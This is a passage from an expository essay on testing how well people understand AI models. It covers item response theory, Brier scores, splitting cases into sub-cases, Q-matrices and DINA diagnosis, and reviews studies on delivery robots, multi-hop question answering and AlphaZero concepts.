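The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's right and wrong answers. If the difficult maps have b = 1 and the easy ones b = −1, the first person's ability is about 1 and the second person's is about 0. But to put both sets of maps on one scale, the tester needs some people who took both sets or some maps that appeared in both.

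The formula implies that a person with very low ability will almost always be wrong. On a map with two routes, they will be right half the time. Some researchers therefore add the chance of guessing, c, for each case:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This method applies the earlier correction for guessing to one case at a time. *Some Comments About Guessing* objects that the method treats guessing as a property of the question that affects everyone equally, although some people guess more readily than others.

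Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, used the simplest form to test whether people learn more from explanations they can ask for. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 107. The model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first predicted its output on a set of cases without help, which measured their intuition. In the learning phase, they predicted the output for a new case, saw the model's actual output and received explanations. They then predicted the output for the same case with a few attributes changed. Finally, they predicted the first set of cases again, without explanations.

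One group, of 54 people, received all the explanations at once in a written report. The other 53 people chose questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and a chatbot answered them. The groups did not differ significantly in the first test. In the last test, the group that had asked questions did significantly better (p = 0.004), even though its members reported no greater understanding or confidence.

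The participants who improved most had asked more often what would happen if a single attribute changed. But they and the participants who improved least both rated the answers to that question as the least useful. Mindlin and colleagues compared only 15 people in each group, and people who were more interested in the task may simply have asked more questions.

Item response theory probably made little difference to the main result. In the theory's simplest form, people who predict the same cases and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, whichever ones they got right. Mindlin and colleagues compared the groups with a test that uses only the order of the scores. If everyone saw the same cases, counting correct predictions would have put people in the same order, apart from small estimation errors.

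The exclusions are a bigger concern. To catch careless participants, the researchers added a random attribute called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always described as the least important. They excluded people who used it to justify their final predictions, but some of those people may have been trying hard and misunderstood the explanations. If more people misunderstood the written report in this way than misunderstood the chatbot, the exclusions would have made the report look better than it was.

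### Asking how sure people are

Two people can make the same wrong prediction with very different levels of confidence. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 with every prediction, but a 7 doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects to be right 70% of the time. If the tester asks for a percentage instead, the Brier score, first devised for weather forecasts, can combine confidence and correctness in one number. For each prediction, the tester subtracts the person's stated probability of being right from 1 if they were right or from 0 if they were wrong. The score is the average of the squared differences, so lower is better.

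Suppose that two people each predict four maps with two routes, and both get three right. The first is 90% sure every time:

(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.9²) / 4 = 0.21

The second is also 90% sure of the three correct predictions but only 60% sure of the wrong one:

(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.6²) / 4 ≈ 0.10

Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. The first person was right on three maps out of four but scored barely better than that, because they were so sure of their wrong prediction on the fourth. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so they can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hiding their confidence.

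Koujalgi and colleagues considered confidence a promising measure to add but left it to later work. They were more doubtful about measuring how quickly people predict, which would penalize those who like to read everything before they answer.

A test could combine confidence with Loss in Value by asking people to divide 100% among the robot's routes and weighting each route's loss by the probability they gave it. In the mud case with three routes, someone who gives 50% to the six-step route, 40% to the mud route and 10% to the ten-step route has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8. Someone who swaps the last two probabilities is just as sure of the correct route, but their expected loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.7.

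## Breaking a complex case into smaller cases

Partial credit and confidence ratings make a score more precise, but they don't show which of the robot's rules a person has got wrong. A tester can find out by splitting a complex case into sub-cases that each contain part of it. The tester lists everything in the complex case that affects the model's action, builds a sub-case for each item, and asks for a prediction on each sub-case and then on the whole case.

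Suppose a map has a four-step route with one mud square and a charger, and a six-step route with neither. The robot loses 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 points on the short route and 6 on the long one, so it goes through the mud. Mud and chargers both affect the total, so the tester needs a sub-case for each.

Removing the charger from the map leaves the familiar mud case, where the short route has a penalty of 7 and the robot takes the longer one. Removing only the mud doesn't produce a useful charger case, because the short route would have a penalty of 1 and people would predict it correctly just because it is shorter. The tester also has to move the charger to the longer route. The short route's four plain steps then have a total penalty of 4, and the longer route's six steps past the charger have a total penalty of 3. The robot takes the longer route, which people have no reason to predict unless they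 know about chargers.

Four people who all know that each step costs a point, but differ in what else they know, would do as follows:

| Knows | Mud case | Charger case | Combined case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Only the mud rule | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only the charger rule | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Both rules | Right | Right | Right |

Three of the four people get the combined case right, including the one who knows neither rule and picked the shortest route. The only one who gets it wrong knows the rule about mud but not the other rule. If a tester used only combined cases like this one, someone who knew neither rule and then learned the one about mud would go from a perfect score to zero, and the tester would conclude that the lesson had done harm.

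The two sub-cases give each of the four people a different pair of results. A single map with two routes could not separate all four, because a prediction on it can only be right or wrong. Someone who guesses still has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both sub-cases right and misleading the tester. With three maps for each rule, the chance of guessing all six routes correctly falls to 1 in 64.

### Testing the parts and then the whole

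Someone can pass both sub-cases and still have a rule wrong. Suppose a fifth person knows what chargers do but believes the robot never enters mud. They correctly predict that it will go round the mud in the mud case and past the charger in the charger case. In the combined case, they wrongly predict the dry route. A sixth person, who thinks each mud square adds 10 points, makes the same wrong prediction.

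When someone predicts all the smaller cases correctly but gets the complex case wrong, the tester should look for a missing smaller case. In this example, the missing case is a map on which crossing the mud is better than going round it. If the four-step route has one mud square and the way round takes eight steps, the robot goes through the mud, because that route totals 7 and the way round totals 8. The fifth and sixth people would both predict that the robot goes round.

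*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) used a similar sequence to teach people about a delivery robot much like the invented one. The robot lost three times as many points for mud as for a step, and it gained points for recharging. Participants knew that all three affected its score but had to work out by how much from watching it. In one demonstration, the robot took two extra steps to avoid mud, so the penalty for mud had to be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. Another demonstration put an upper limit on the mud penalty. The lessons compared mud with steps, then recharging with steps, and then all three together.

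One group only watched demonstrations. A second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they were wrong. A third group had the same tests and corrections, but after a wrong answer they also got another demonstration and new tests on what they had missed until they got it right. Everyone then predicted the robot's routes on new maps. The researchers scored these predictions with a measure that works like Loss in Value, so lower is better. Among the 204 people they analysed, the average loss was 0.42 in the first group, 0.29 in the second and 0.24 in the third. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

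The experiment compared ways of responding to mistakes, so it can't show whether dividing the material helped. An earlier study by the same group, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found no effect when the factors that guide the robot's decisions were introduced step by step. Smaller cases may be more useful for testing what people know than for teaching them.

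On a map with many possible routes, the tester can also learn from which wrong route someone predicted. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) examined the wrong routes that people had predicted in an earlier study with a similar robot. On one map, two routes made up most of the wrong answers. They had the same number of steps and crossed the same amount of mud, and both would make sense to someone who thought that the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps. It is therefore better to group wrong predictions by the belief that would lead to them than to treat each route as a separate mistake.

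### Showing people how the model handles the parts

A tester can also run the model on the sub-cases and show people the results as an explanation. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) did this with multi-hop questions, which require joining several facts. One question asked for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. It splits into who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who his mother is (Barbara Bush).

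The researchers trained a small language model to answer the main questions from passages of Wikipedia. They did not train it on sub-questions, because they wanted its answers to reflect what it had learned from the main task. They then chose 100 questions, of which the model had answered 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and asked 50 people to say whether each main answer was right. Each person judged 20 questions in each of five conditions and never saw the same question twice:

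| Shown with the main question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's main answer | 58.2% |
| Main answer and sub-questions | 56.6% |
| Main answer, sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
| Sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 53.1% |
| Sub-questions, the model's answers to them and the source passage | 57.0% |

The 63.5% score was significantly higher than every other result, and guessing would have scored 50%. Sub-questions without the model's answers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from seeing how the question breaks down. The improvement was small, about one more correct prediction in every 20 questions.

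Nearly all of the improvement came from people spotting more of the model's wrong answers. They accepted a little over 80% of its correct main answers with or without the sub-answers. Judging from the averages, they caught about 45% of its wrong main answers when they saw the sub-answers and about a third when they saw only the main answer.

They probably didn't catch more because the sub-answers were a weak guide to whether the main answer was right. The researchers drew the 100 questions from a larger set of 676. On that larger set, the model answered 85% of the sub-questions correctly when its main answer was right and 64% when it was wrong. If half the main answers are wrong, a wrong sub-answer comes with a wrong main answer about 70% of the time, and a correct sub-answer comes with a correct main answer only about 57% of the time. When people saw the sub-answers alongside the main answer,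 they also had no passage to check them against. They could still notice when the answer to the last sub-question differed from the main answer, since the two should be the same.

The 100 questions had fairly good sub-questions. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used three existing programs to split 60 of the questions. One question asked what the French call the war during which the Prussians occupied a certain pavilion. One program put the sub-question about what the French call "the war" before the one about which war it was. Thirty new people saw the programs' sub-questions and the model's answers to them, and predicted correctly 58.3%, 57.7% and 53.1% of the time with the three programs. None of these results was noticeably better than when people in the first experiment saw only the main answer, although the people and some of the questions were different.

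The researchers also had people rank the sub-questions and sub-answers by quality. People generally ranked the program that led to 53.1% above the one that led to 57.7%, even though the second program's sub-questions were significantly more useful for prediction. A tester who chooses a way of splitting cases based on people's preferences could therefore choose a worse one.

Xie and colleagues asked people whether an answer was right, which is easier than predicting what the answer would be. People also saw the sub-answers for the question they were judging, so they might have learned only about that question. The experiment did not test whether they could predict the model better on new questions without sub-answers.

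### Asking about the next step and the destination

When an action has many steps, the tester can split the action instead of the situation. A person might know where a robot will end up without knowing which way it will turn first, or the reverse. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested these two kinds of knowledge separately in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*.

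Twenty-six people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid by steering it themselves. The robot was supposed to learn to go to a preferred goal if it was close enough, and otherwise to another goal. After the first and last rounds of teaching, participants saw the robot in five random positions and predicted its next action in each. They then saw five starting positions and predicted whether it would end at the preferred goal, the other goal or neither. One group watched sample routes after each round of teaching, which showed what the robot had learned so far. The average scores out of 5 were as follows:

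| Prediction | Sample routes during teaching | After first round | After last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | No | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Next action | Yes | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Final goal | No | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Final goal | Yes | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The group that watched sample routes did significantly better on both kinds of prediction. However, each person predicted the robot they had taught, and this group had taught theirs better. By the end, all of this group's robots could reach a goal from every position, so "neither" was never the right answer, while some of the other group's robots still got stuck. Part of the difference in the final scores may therefore come from having an easier robot to predict. The scores for the final goal also leave out six people because of a data processing error.

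People predicted the goal better than the next action, but they didn't necessarily understand the robot's destinations better than its movements. Gu and colleagues point out that several actions may be about equally good. If a destination is three squares up and three to the right on open ground, the robot can start in either direction without lengthening its route. Someone who knew all its rules would always predict the destination correctly but could only guess the first step. To avoid penalizing them, the tester should accept any step that the robot rates as highly as the one it took.

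### When the parts do not predict the whole

People sometimes know how to handle each part of a problem but can't put the parts together. Hefferman and Koedinger (1997), in *The Composition Effect in Symbolizing*, studied this with 79 school students beginning algebra. In one problem, Ann starts 800 yards from a dock and rows towards it for m minutes at 40 yards a minute. Some students had to write an expression for her distance from the dock (800 − 40m). Others received the problem in two parts, which asked how far Ann is from the dock after rowing y yards (800 − y) and how far she rows in m minutes (40m).

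Heffernan and Koedinger counted the split version as correct only if a student got both parts right, yet students still did worse on the undivided version. They concluded that combining the parts is a separate skill. A test-taker might similarly know what mud and chargers do but fail to weigh one against the other, though this experiment did not test predictions about an AI model.

LearnLab's *Composition Effect Kao Roll*, a page from a learning research centre, expresses the effect as an inequality:

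P(whole correct) < P(part A correct) × P(part B correct)

To see whether combining the rules is difficult in itself, a tester can compare the success rate on the combined case with the share of people who got both smaller cases right. This is safer than multiplying the success rates on the two smaller cases, which assumes that people who know one rule are no more likely than others to know the other. If 80% of people get the mud case right and 80% get the charger case right, the product is 64%. But if the same 80% know both rules, the tester should expect 80% on the combined case. A success rate of 50% would be below both figures and would suggest that combining the rules is difficult.

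LearnLab also describes a case where a whole problem could be easier than its parts. If a geometry problem has a complicated diagram, students who solve the whole problem have to make sense of the diagram only once, while students who solve the parts separately may have to do it each time. A tester who asks about mud and chargers separately on the same crowded map could cause the same repeated work, and would do better to draw a simple map for each question.

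The model's rules can also interact in ways that no sub-case covers. The robot gets 3 points off for passing a charger, but only once. Someone who thinks that every charger counts will still pass the mud case, the charger case and the combined case, because no route in them has more than one charger. But if the choice is between four plain steps and eight steps past two chargers, they will calculate a total of 2 points for the longer route instead of 5, and wrongly predict that the robot takes it.

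Lee and colleagues' second task involved an interaction between two distances. An agent could pick up a skateboard and then move with less effort, so whether the detour was worthwhile depended on both how far away the skateboard was and how far the goal was from there. A sub-case about only one of those distances would not be enough to determine whether the agent should take the detour. People's average loss was 0.45 on this task, compared with 0.18 on the delivery task. But the interaction may not be the only cause. Narayan used closely related tasks and attributes the difficulty of the skateboard task to smaller differences in effort between the routes.

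A bigger problem for sub-cases is that a model may not get its answer by working through the parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three models on 1,000 multi-hop questions and on two sub-questions for each. One question was in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film it was, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by looking near the words "Guns N' Roses", without working out the film.

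Such mismatches were common. The percentages below count an answer as correct if it nearly matched the expected wording:

| Result | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer right, both sub-answers right | 36.3% | 47.4% | 40.9% |
| Main answer right, at least one sub-answer wrong | 34.8% | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Main answer wrong, both sub-answers right | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Main answer wrong, at least one sub-answer wrong | 24.7% | 19.0% | 28.6% |

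When a model got both sub-questions right, it got the main question right about 90% of the time. When it got at least one wrong, it still got the main question right about half the time or more. So someone who always predicted a wrong main answer from a wrong sub-answer would often be mistaken.

Poor sub-questions are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches. Xie and colleagues suggest they may have affected the results, since a program wrote them, but human annotators checked all 1,000 examples and corrected any errors. The three models date from 2019, and the rates may be very different for newer ones.

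Some of the questions may not have needed two steps. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites an earlier finding that only 27% of the questions in the collection both studies used required combining several facts. Models could answer the others from one passage, for example because the remaining evidence was redundant. The sub-questions for these describe the reasoning that the question's writer expected, but a model can answer correctly without reasoning that way.

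If a model answers by matching words, the sub-cases should test whether people know this. The tester could keep "Guns N' Roses" in the question, replace the description of the film with one that fits no film in the passages, and ask people what the model will answer. People who know that the model matches words will say 1999, while people who believe it first identifies the film may expect it to fail.

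Testers can avoid guessing how a model works by building one whose rules they know. *How to Answer Why* (2020) proposes doing this with a mock-up AI that classifies patients from their symptoms. People would study some of its decisions and then assemble its rules from a set of conditions, such as blood glucose above a certain level. The researcher would count the correct conditions, the missing conditions and the correct links between conditions. The researcher could also build in faults like those that insufficient training data might cause. The sub-cases are certain to follow the model's rules, but the results may not apply to a neural network whose rules nobody knows.

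With a real model, the tester can at least check the list of things that affect its action by removing them one at a time. If removing the charger from the combined map changes the robot's route, the charger mattered. But something can matter even if removing it alone leaves the route unchanged. Removing only the mud lowers the cost of the short route from 4 to 1, but the robot takes that route either way. To discover that the mud matters, the tester would have to remove the charger, which makes the robot switch to the six-step route, and then remove the mud, which makes it switch back.

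## Finding which piece of knowledge a person lacks

A tester with a hundred maps doesn't have to split every one into sub-cases, because most will depend on the same few rules. Answers to many different maps can therefore help show whether someone knows the mud rule. Researchers who study teaching use the term "knowledge component" for each separable thing a person must know, such as the robot's mud rule or its charger rule.

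Educational testers record which questions require which components in a table known as a Q-matrix. Each row is a case and each column is a component. A 1 means that people need the component to predict the case correctly. For the mud case, the charger case and the combined case, the table would look like this:

| Case | Mud rule | Charger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mud case | 1 | 0 |
| Charger case | 0 | 1 |
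| Combined case | 1 | 1 |

### Working back from answers to components

The tester also has to assume how often people with and without the necessary components answer correctly. A popular model for this is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, define it with two probabilities for each case:

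P(correct) = 1 − s, if the person has every component the case requires

P(correct) = g, if the person lacks at least one of them

The slip rate, s, is the chance that someone who knows enough still gets the case wrong, perhaps by adding up the points incorrectly. The guess rate, g, is the chance that someone who doesn't know enough gets it right. DINA assumes that knowing about chargers can't make up for not knowing about mud when a case requires both. It also assumes that a person's answers are independent given which components they know, so a slip on one map doesn't make a slip on the next more likely.

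"Guess" is a slightly misleading name for g. Someone who doesn't know the mud rule will usually pick the shorter route in the mud case and be wrong, so g can be far below 50% even with only two routes.

Suppose a test has three maps that require only the mud rule and three that require only the charger rule. On every map, people who know the required rule answer wrongly with probability s = 0.1, and people who don't know it answer correctly with probability g = 0.2. Half of all people know each rule. One person gets all three mud maps right but only one charger map. The probability of getting all three mud maps right is 0.9³ = 0.729 for someone who knows the mud rule and 0.2³ = 0.008 for someone who doesn't. The chance that this person knows the mud rule is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.008), or about 99%. For the charger rule, the corresponding values are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and 0.2 × 0.8²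 = 0.128, which give a chance of about 7%. The tester should therefore teach this person the charger rule. Item response theory gives each person a single ability score, which here would reflect only that they got four of the six maps right.

The diagnosis depends on the tester filling in the Q-matrix correctly. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) used DINA to draw up skill profiles for students who took three physics tests. It warns that wrong entries in the matrix can lead to wrong diagnoses, and it also used the DINA results to look for entries that needed correcting.

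In practice, testers rarely know the slip and guess rates in advance and have to estimate them from the same answers. Gu and Xu proved that this is possible only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

- Each component has at least one case that requires it and nothing else.
- At least three cases require each component.
- After setting aside one single-component case for each component, no two columns of the remaining table are the same.

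The test with one mud case, one charger case and one combined case fails because only two cases require each rule. Adding more combined cases doesn't help, since every one of them puts a 1 in both columns. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 people taking a test of this kind, with two single-component cases, eight combined ones and a true guess rate of 20% on every case. Two sets of estimates fitted the answers equally well. One put the guess rates for the two single-component cases at about 20% each, and the other put them at 32% and 5%. A test with three cases for each rule and no combined cases meets all three conditions.

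*Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) reports that, in a well-known set of answers to questions about subtracting fractions, DINA often classified people who got everything wrong as having most of the skills. Skills that appear only together with other skills are especially hard to assess. If chargers appeared only on maps with mud, people who didn't know the mud rule would do badly on those maps whether or not they knew about chargers. Their answers couldn't be used to tell whether they knew about chargers, so the estimate would depend on how common that knowledge is in the group.

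### When ignorance gives the right answer

DINA works badly on the combined case from the table of four people. It assigns the same chance of a correct answer to everyone who lacks at least one rule. In fact, the person who knows only the mud rule has a 0% chance and is the only one of the four who gets it wrong, while the person who knows only the charger rule and the person who knows neither rule each have a 100% chance.

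Suppose a tester uses the mud case, the charger case and four maps like the combined case, again with s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, and considers all four states of knowledge equally likely at the start. Someone who knows neither rule gets the first two maps wrong and the other four right. Under DINA, the probability of these answers is 0.1² × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066 for a person who knows both rules and 0.8² × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.0010 for a person who knows neither. After including the two states in which a person knows only one rule, the tester would conclude there is an 84% chance that this person knows both.

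If the tester estimated the guess rate from real answers, it would be higher for the combined maps, and the mistake would shrink. But the tester would still lose the most useful information from these maps, that people who know only the mud rule get them wrong.

Other models share this problem with DINA. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) reports that most models of this kind assume monotonicity, meaning that knowing more never makes a correct answer less likely. For DINA, *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) ensures this by requiring 1 − s to be greater than g. The assumption fails in the combined case, where learning only the mud rule makes a correct answer less likely. If people who know both rules sometimes slip, they may also do worse than people who know neither.

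A more general version of DINA can give each combination of components its own probability, but it has more quantities to estimate and may still assume monotonicity. It is easier to change the map. Suppose the short route has four steps and one mud square, and the long route has eight steps and passes a charger. The four people would add up the points as follows:

| Knows | Short route | Long route | Prediction |
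|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 4 | 8 | Wrong |
| Only the mud rule | 7 | 8 | Wrong |
| Only the charger rule | 4 | 5 | Wrong |
| Both rules | 7 | 5 | Right |

On this map, only someone who knows both rules will predict the long route, as DINA requires. A tester can find such maps by working out beforehand what a person in each state of knowledge would predict.

### Modelling what people believe instead

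DINA can show that someone lacks the mud rule, but not what they believe in its place. Research on school arithmetic offers another approach. As *MalruleLib* (2026) recounts, Brown and Burton argued in the 1970s that children make many of their mistakes by consistently following a faulty procedure. Their BUGGY models described each faulty procedure as a small change to the correct one. Brown and Burton used the models to explain mistakes, predict new ones and generate diagnostic tests.

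Several faulty rules can lead to the same wrong answer. In the original combined case, someone who wrongly predicts the dry route might not know about chargers, might think the robot never enters mud, or might think mud adds 10 points. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), which concerns mistakes in algebra, proposes asking a follow-up question that the candidate rules answer differently. Here, a map with a charger but no mud would identify the person who doesn't know about chargers. To distinguish the other two, the tester could offer a four-step route through one mud square and a dry route of 16 steps. Someone who thinks mud adds 10 points will predict the muddy route, which they would score at 14 points against 16, while someone who thinks the robot never enters mud will predict the dry one. The paper cautions that a rule that fits a person's answers may not be how they reasoned.

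Lee and colleagues, who study delivery robots, define components finely enough to capture some of these mistakes. Each component is a limit on the robot's rewards or penalties. For example, one component is that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. An upper limit on the mud penalty is a separate component. Someone who thinks the robot never enters mud has learned the lower limit but not the upper one, so they need to see the robot walk through mud.

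### Choosing demonstrations by what people expect

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. People can learn a policy by watching the robot and working out which rewards and penalties would explain its behaviour, a process researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In an earlier study, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons asked which demonstrations would teach people the most.

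Their idea was to show people behavior they wouldn't have expected. Suppose someone thinks the penalty for crossing a mud square could be anything from 0 to 10 points, all equally plausible. They see the robot take two extra steps to avoid one mud square, so they rule out values below 2. Seeing another two-step detour would teach them nothing. But if they see the robot walk through mud to avoid four extra steps, they can also rule out values above 4, which leaves a quarter of the range they still considered possible.

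The researchers automated this choice. Their program samples beliefs that the learner might still hold, works out the route the learner would expect under each one, and compares these routes with the robot's actual route. It then picks the demonstration that rules out the most beliefs. An older method compared the robot's route only with routes that departed from it by a single action and then continued as well as possible. People seldom think of such alternatives. For example, someone who expects the robot to avoid mud expects it to do so for the whole route.

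The researchers used the same idea to estimate how hard a test map would be before anyone had tried it. They measured the share of a learner's possible beliefs that lead to the correct prediction. For the person who has seen one demonstration and thinks mud adds between 2 and 10 points, another two-step detour is an easy test because all of these beliefs give the right answer. A choice between one mud square and four extra steps is hard because only a quarter of them do.

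To test both ideas, the researchers recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212. Each person learned three tasks:

| Task | What affects the score besides the number of actions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Mud and recharging | 5 |
| Tiles | Two kinds of tile with different penalties | 5 |
| Skateboard | Riding a skateboard or using a special path, both of which make moving cheaper | 7 |

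People knew which features affected the score but had to work out how much each one mattered. Abstract shapes and colours replaced the mud and other objects, so people couldn't rely on what they knew about real mud. After each task's demonstrations, they predicted the best route in two easy, two medium and two hard environments they hadn't seen. They were right 86% of the time in the easy environments, 71% in the medium ones and 40% in the hard ones. They were also less confident in the harder ones, so the difficulty measure seems to work.

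The new way of choosing demonstrations made no significant difference overall. On hard tests, people who saw the new demonstrations were right 44% of the time, against 37% with the older method (p = 0.048). On easy tests, they were right less often (83% against 90%, p = 0.002). They also found the lessons more tiring and watched the demonstrations slightly more often.

The loss on easy tests came from the half of the new-demonstration group who learned about all the features at once. They got only 75% of the easy tests right. The other half learned about a few features at a time and got 91% right, as good as any group. Introducing features gradually had no effect on average, but it may have protected people from demonstrations that were too surprising. The comparison is imperfect because, on two of the tasks, the researchers gave the 75% group somewhat less informative demonstrations at each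 step so that every group would see the same number of demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues later suggested that the new demonstrations had moved past the early material too quickly, without checking that people had learned it. In response, they built a teaching system that tests people after each lesson and keeps a running estimate of what each person believes. The estimate is a large set of weighted possible beliefs. The more a belief conflicts with a demonstration, the more weight it loses. After a wrong prediction, weight shifts towards beliefs that would explain the mistake. The system uses this estimate to choose its next demonstration. Its diagnostic tests look different from the demonstrations and include distracting objects, so that people can't pass just by copying a route.

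The running estimate matters because people learn during these tests. Cognitive diagnosis models such as DINA usually assume that what a person knows stays the same throughout. If someone gets two mud maps wrong, learns the rule from the corrections and gets the next two right, DINA treats all four answers as evidence about the same state of knowledge.

### Asking people to explain or correct a route

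A tester can also ask people for their reasons. Narayan compared three formats for the short tests that followed each lesson about a robot. In the control group, people predicted the robot's route on a new map. A second group predicted the route and explained their prediction in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained why it was wrong, and then gave and explained the correct one. Where possible, this was the wrong route that people in an earlier study had predicted most often for the same map. All three groups saw the same demonstrations and maps, and everyone who made a mistake saw the correct route.

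Thirty-nine people learned about a delivery robot and a skateboarding robot. Fourteen were in a control group, 13 explained their own predictions, and 12 corrected mistakes. They all predicted routes on new maps immediately afterwards, and 30 of them did so again 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions either time, or in how much they felt the tests had improved their understanding.

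Between the two occasions, the average number of correct routes rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. These differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.59), as could the differences in how far people's routes fell short of the best one (p = 0.23). Five of the nine people who didn't come back were from the group that had explained their own predictions, and those who stayed may have been keener or better at the task. Narayan nevertheless concludes that writing explanations and studying mistakes help people remember a policy, but estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group and perhaps as many as 40.

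The explanations may be more useful for diagnosis than for teaching. Two people sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they contained and agreed on 78% of those that both had read. Of the 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs. Two mostly referred back to what they had seen before, and one participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." Someone who copies a route can get a map right without having the component it is meant to test, and DINA would count the correct answer as evidence that they have it. The 15 who discussed trade-offs predicted better than most of the others, although the groups are too small for much confidence. The method also depends on participants' effort, and some wrote very little or nonsense.

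### Concepts that people do not have yet

So far, the tester has been able to name every component of the knowledge a person needs. But a person may also fail to predict a model's actions because the model relies on an idea that nobody has described. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing and became stronger than any human.

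Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on the one it rates best. The researchers recorded the activity inside its neural network along the chosen continuation and along worse ones. The activity at each position is a long list of numbers, z. They searched for another list of numbers, v, that gives the chosen continuation at least as high a score at every step:

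v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(worse)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Among the lists that satisfied the inequalities, they looked for one whose entries were as small as possible in total, which leaves most of them at zero. Sometimes they reversed the inequalities to find things AlphaZero avoided. Each resulting v is a candidate concept, and positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of it.

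The researchers then discarded candidates that were hard to teach or probably familiar to people. To check whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

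Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. The researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer:

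| Grandmaster | Before studying | New puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, and scores fell on two of those concepts, so the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average gain may still be more than chance, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

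The results for single concepts are weaker still. One concept involved unusual long-term sacrifices. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square and later gave up its queen. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none to two out of four, but someone with a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle, the average before studying, would get at least two right about 26% of the time without learning anything.

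Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier and that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. The experiment had no control group to rule this out. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and it improved much less than it did with examples of a concept. They could similarly have given each grandmaster some puzzles from a concept they hadn't studied. If scores had risen just as much on those, the grandmasters would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, or about chess, instead of the particular concepts.

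A Q-matrix for these puzzles would also be unusual because the researchers used AlphaZero's internal activity to decide which puzzles belong to a concept. With the robot, the tester reads the rules and decides which maps require which of them. The researchers admit that it isn't always clear what a concept's puzzles have in common, and that a plan may involve several concepts. A grandmaster could therefore understand the concept a puzzle is supposed to test but fail the puzzle because of another concept that isn't in the table.

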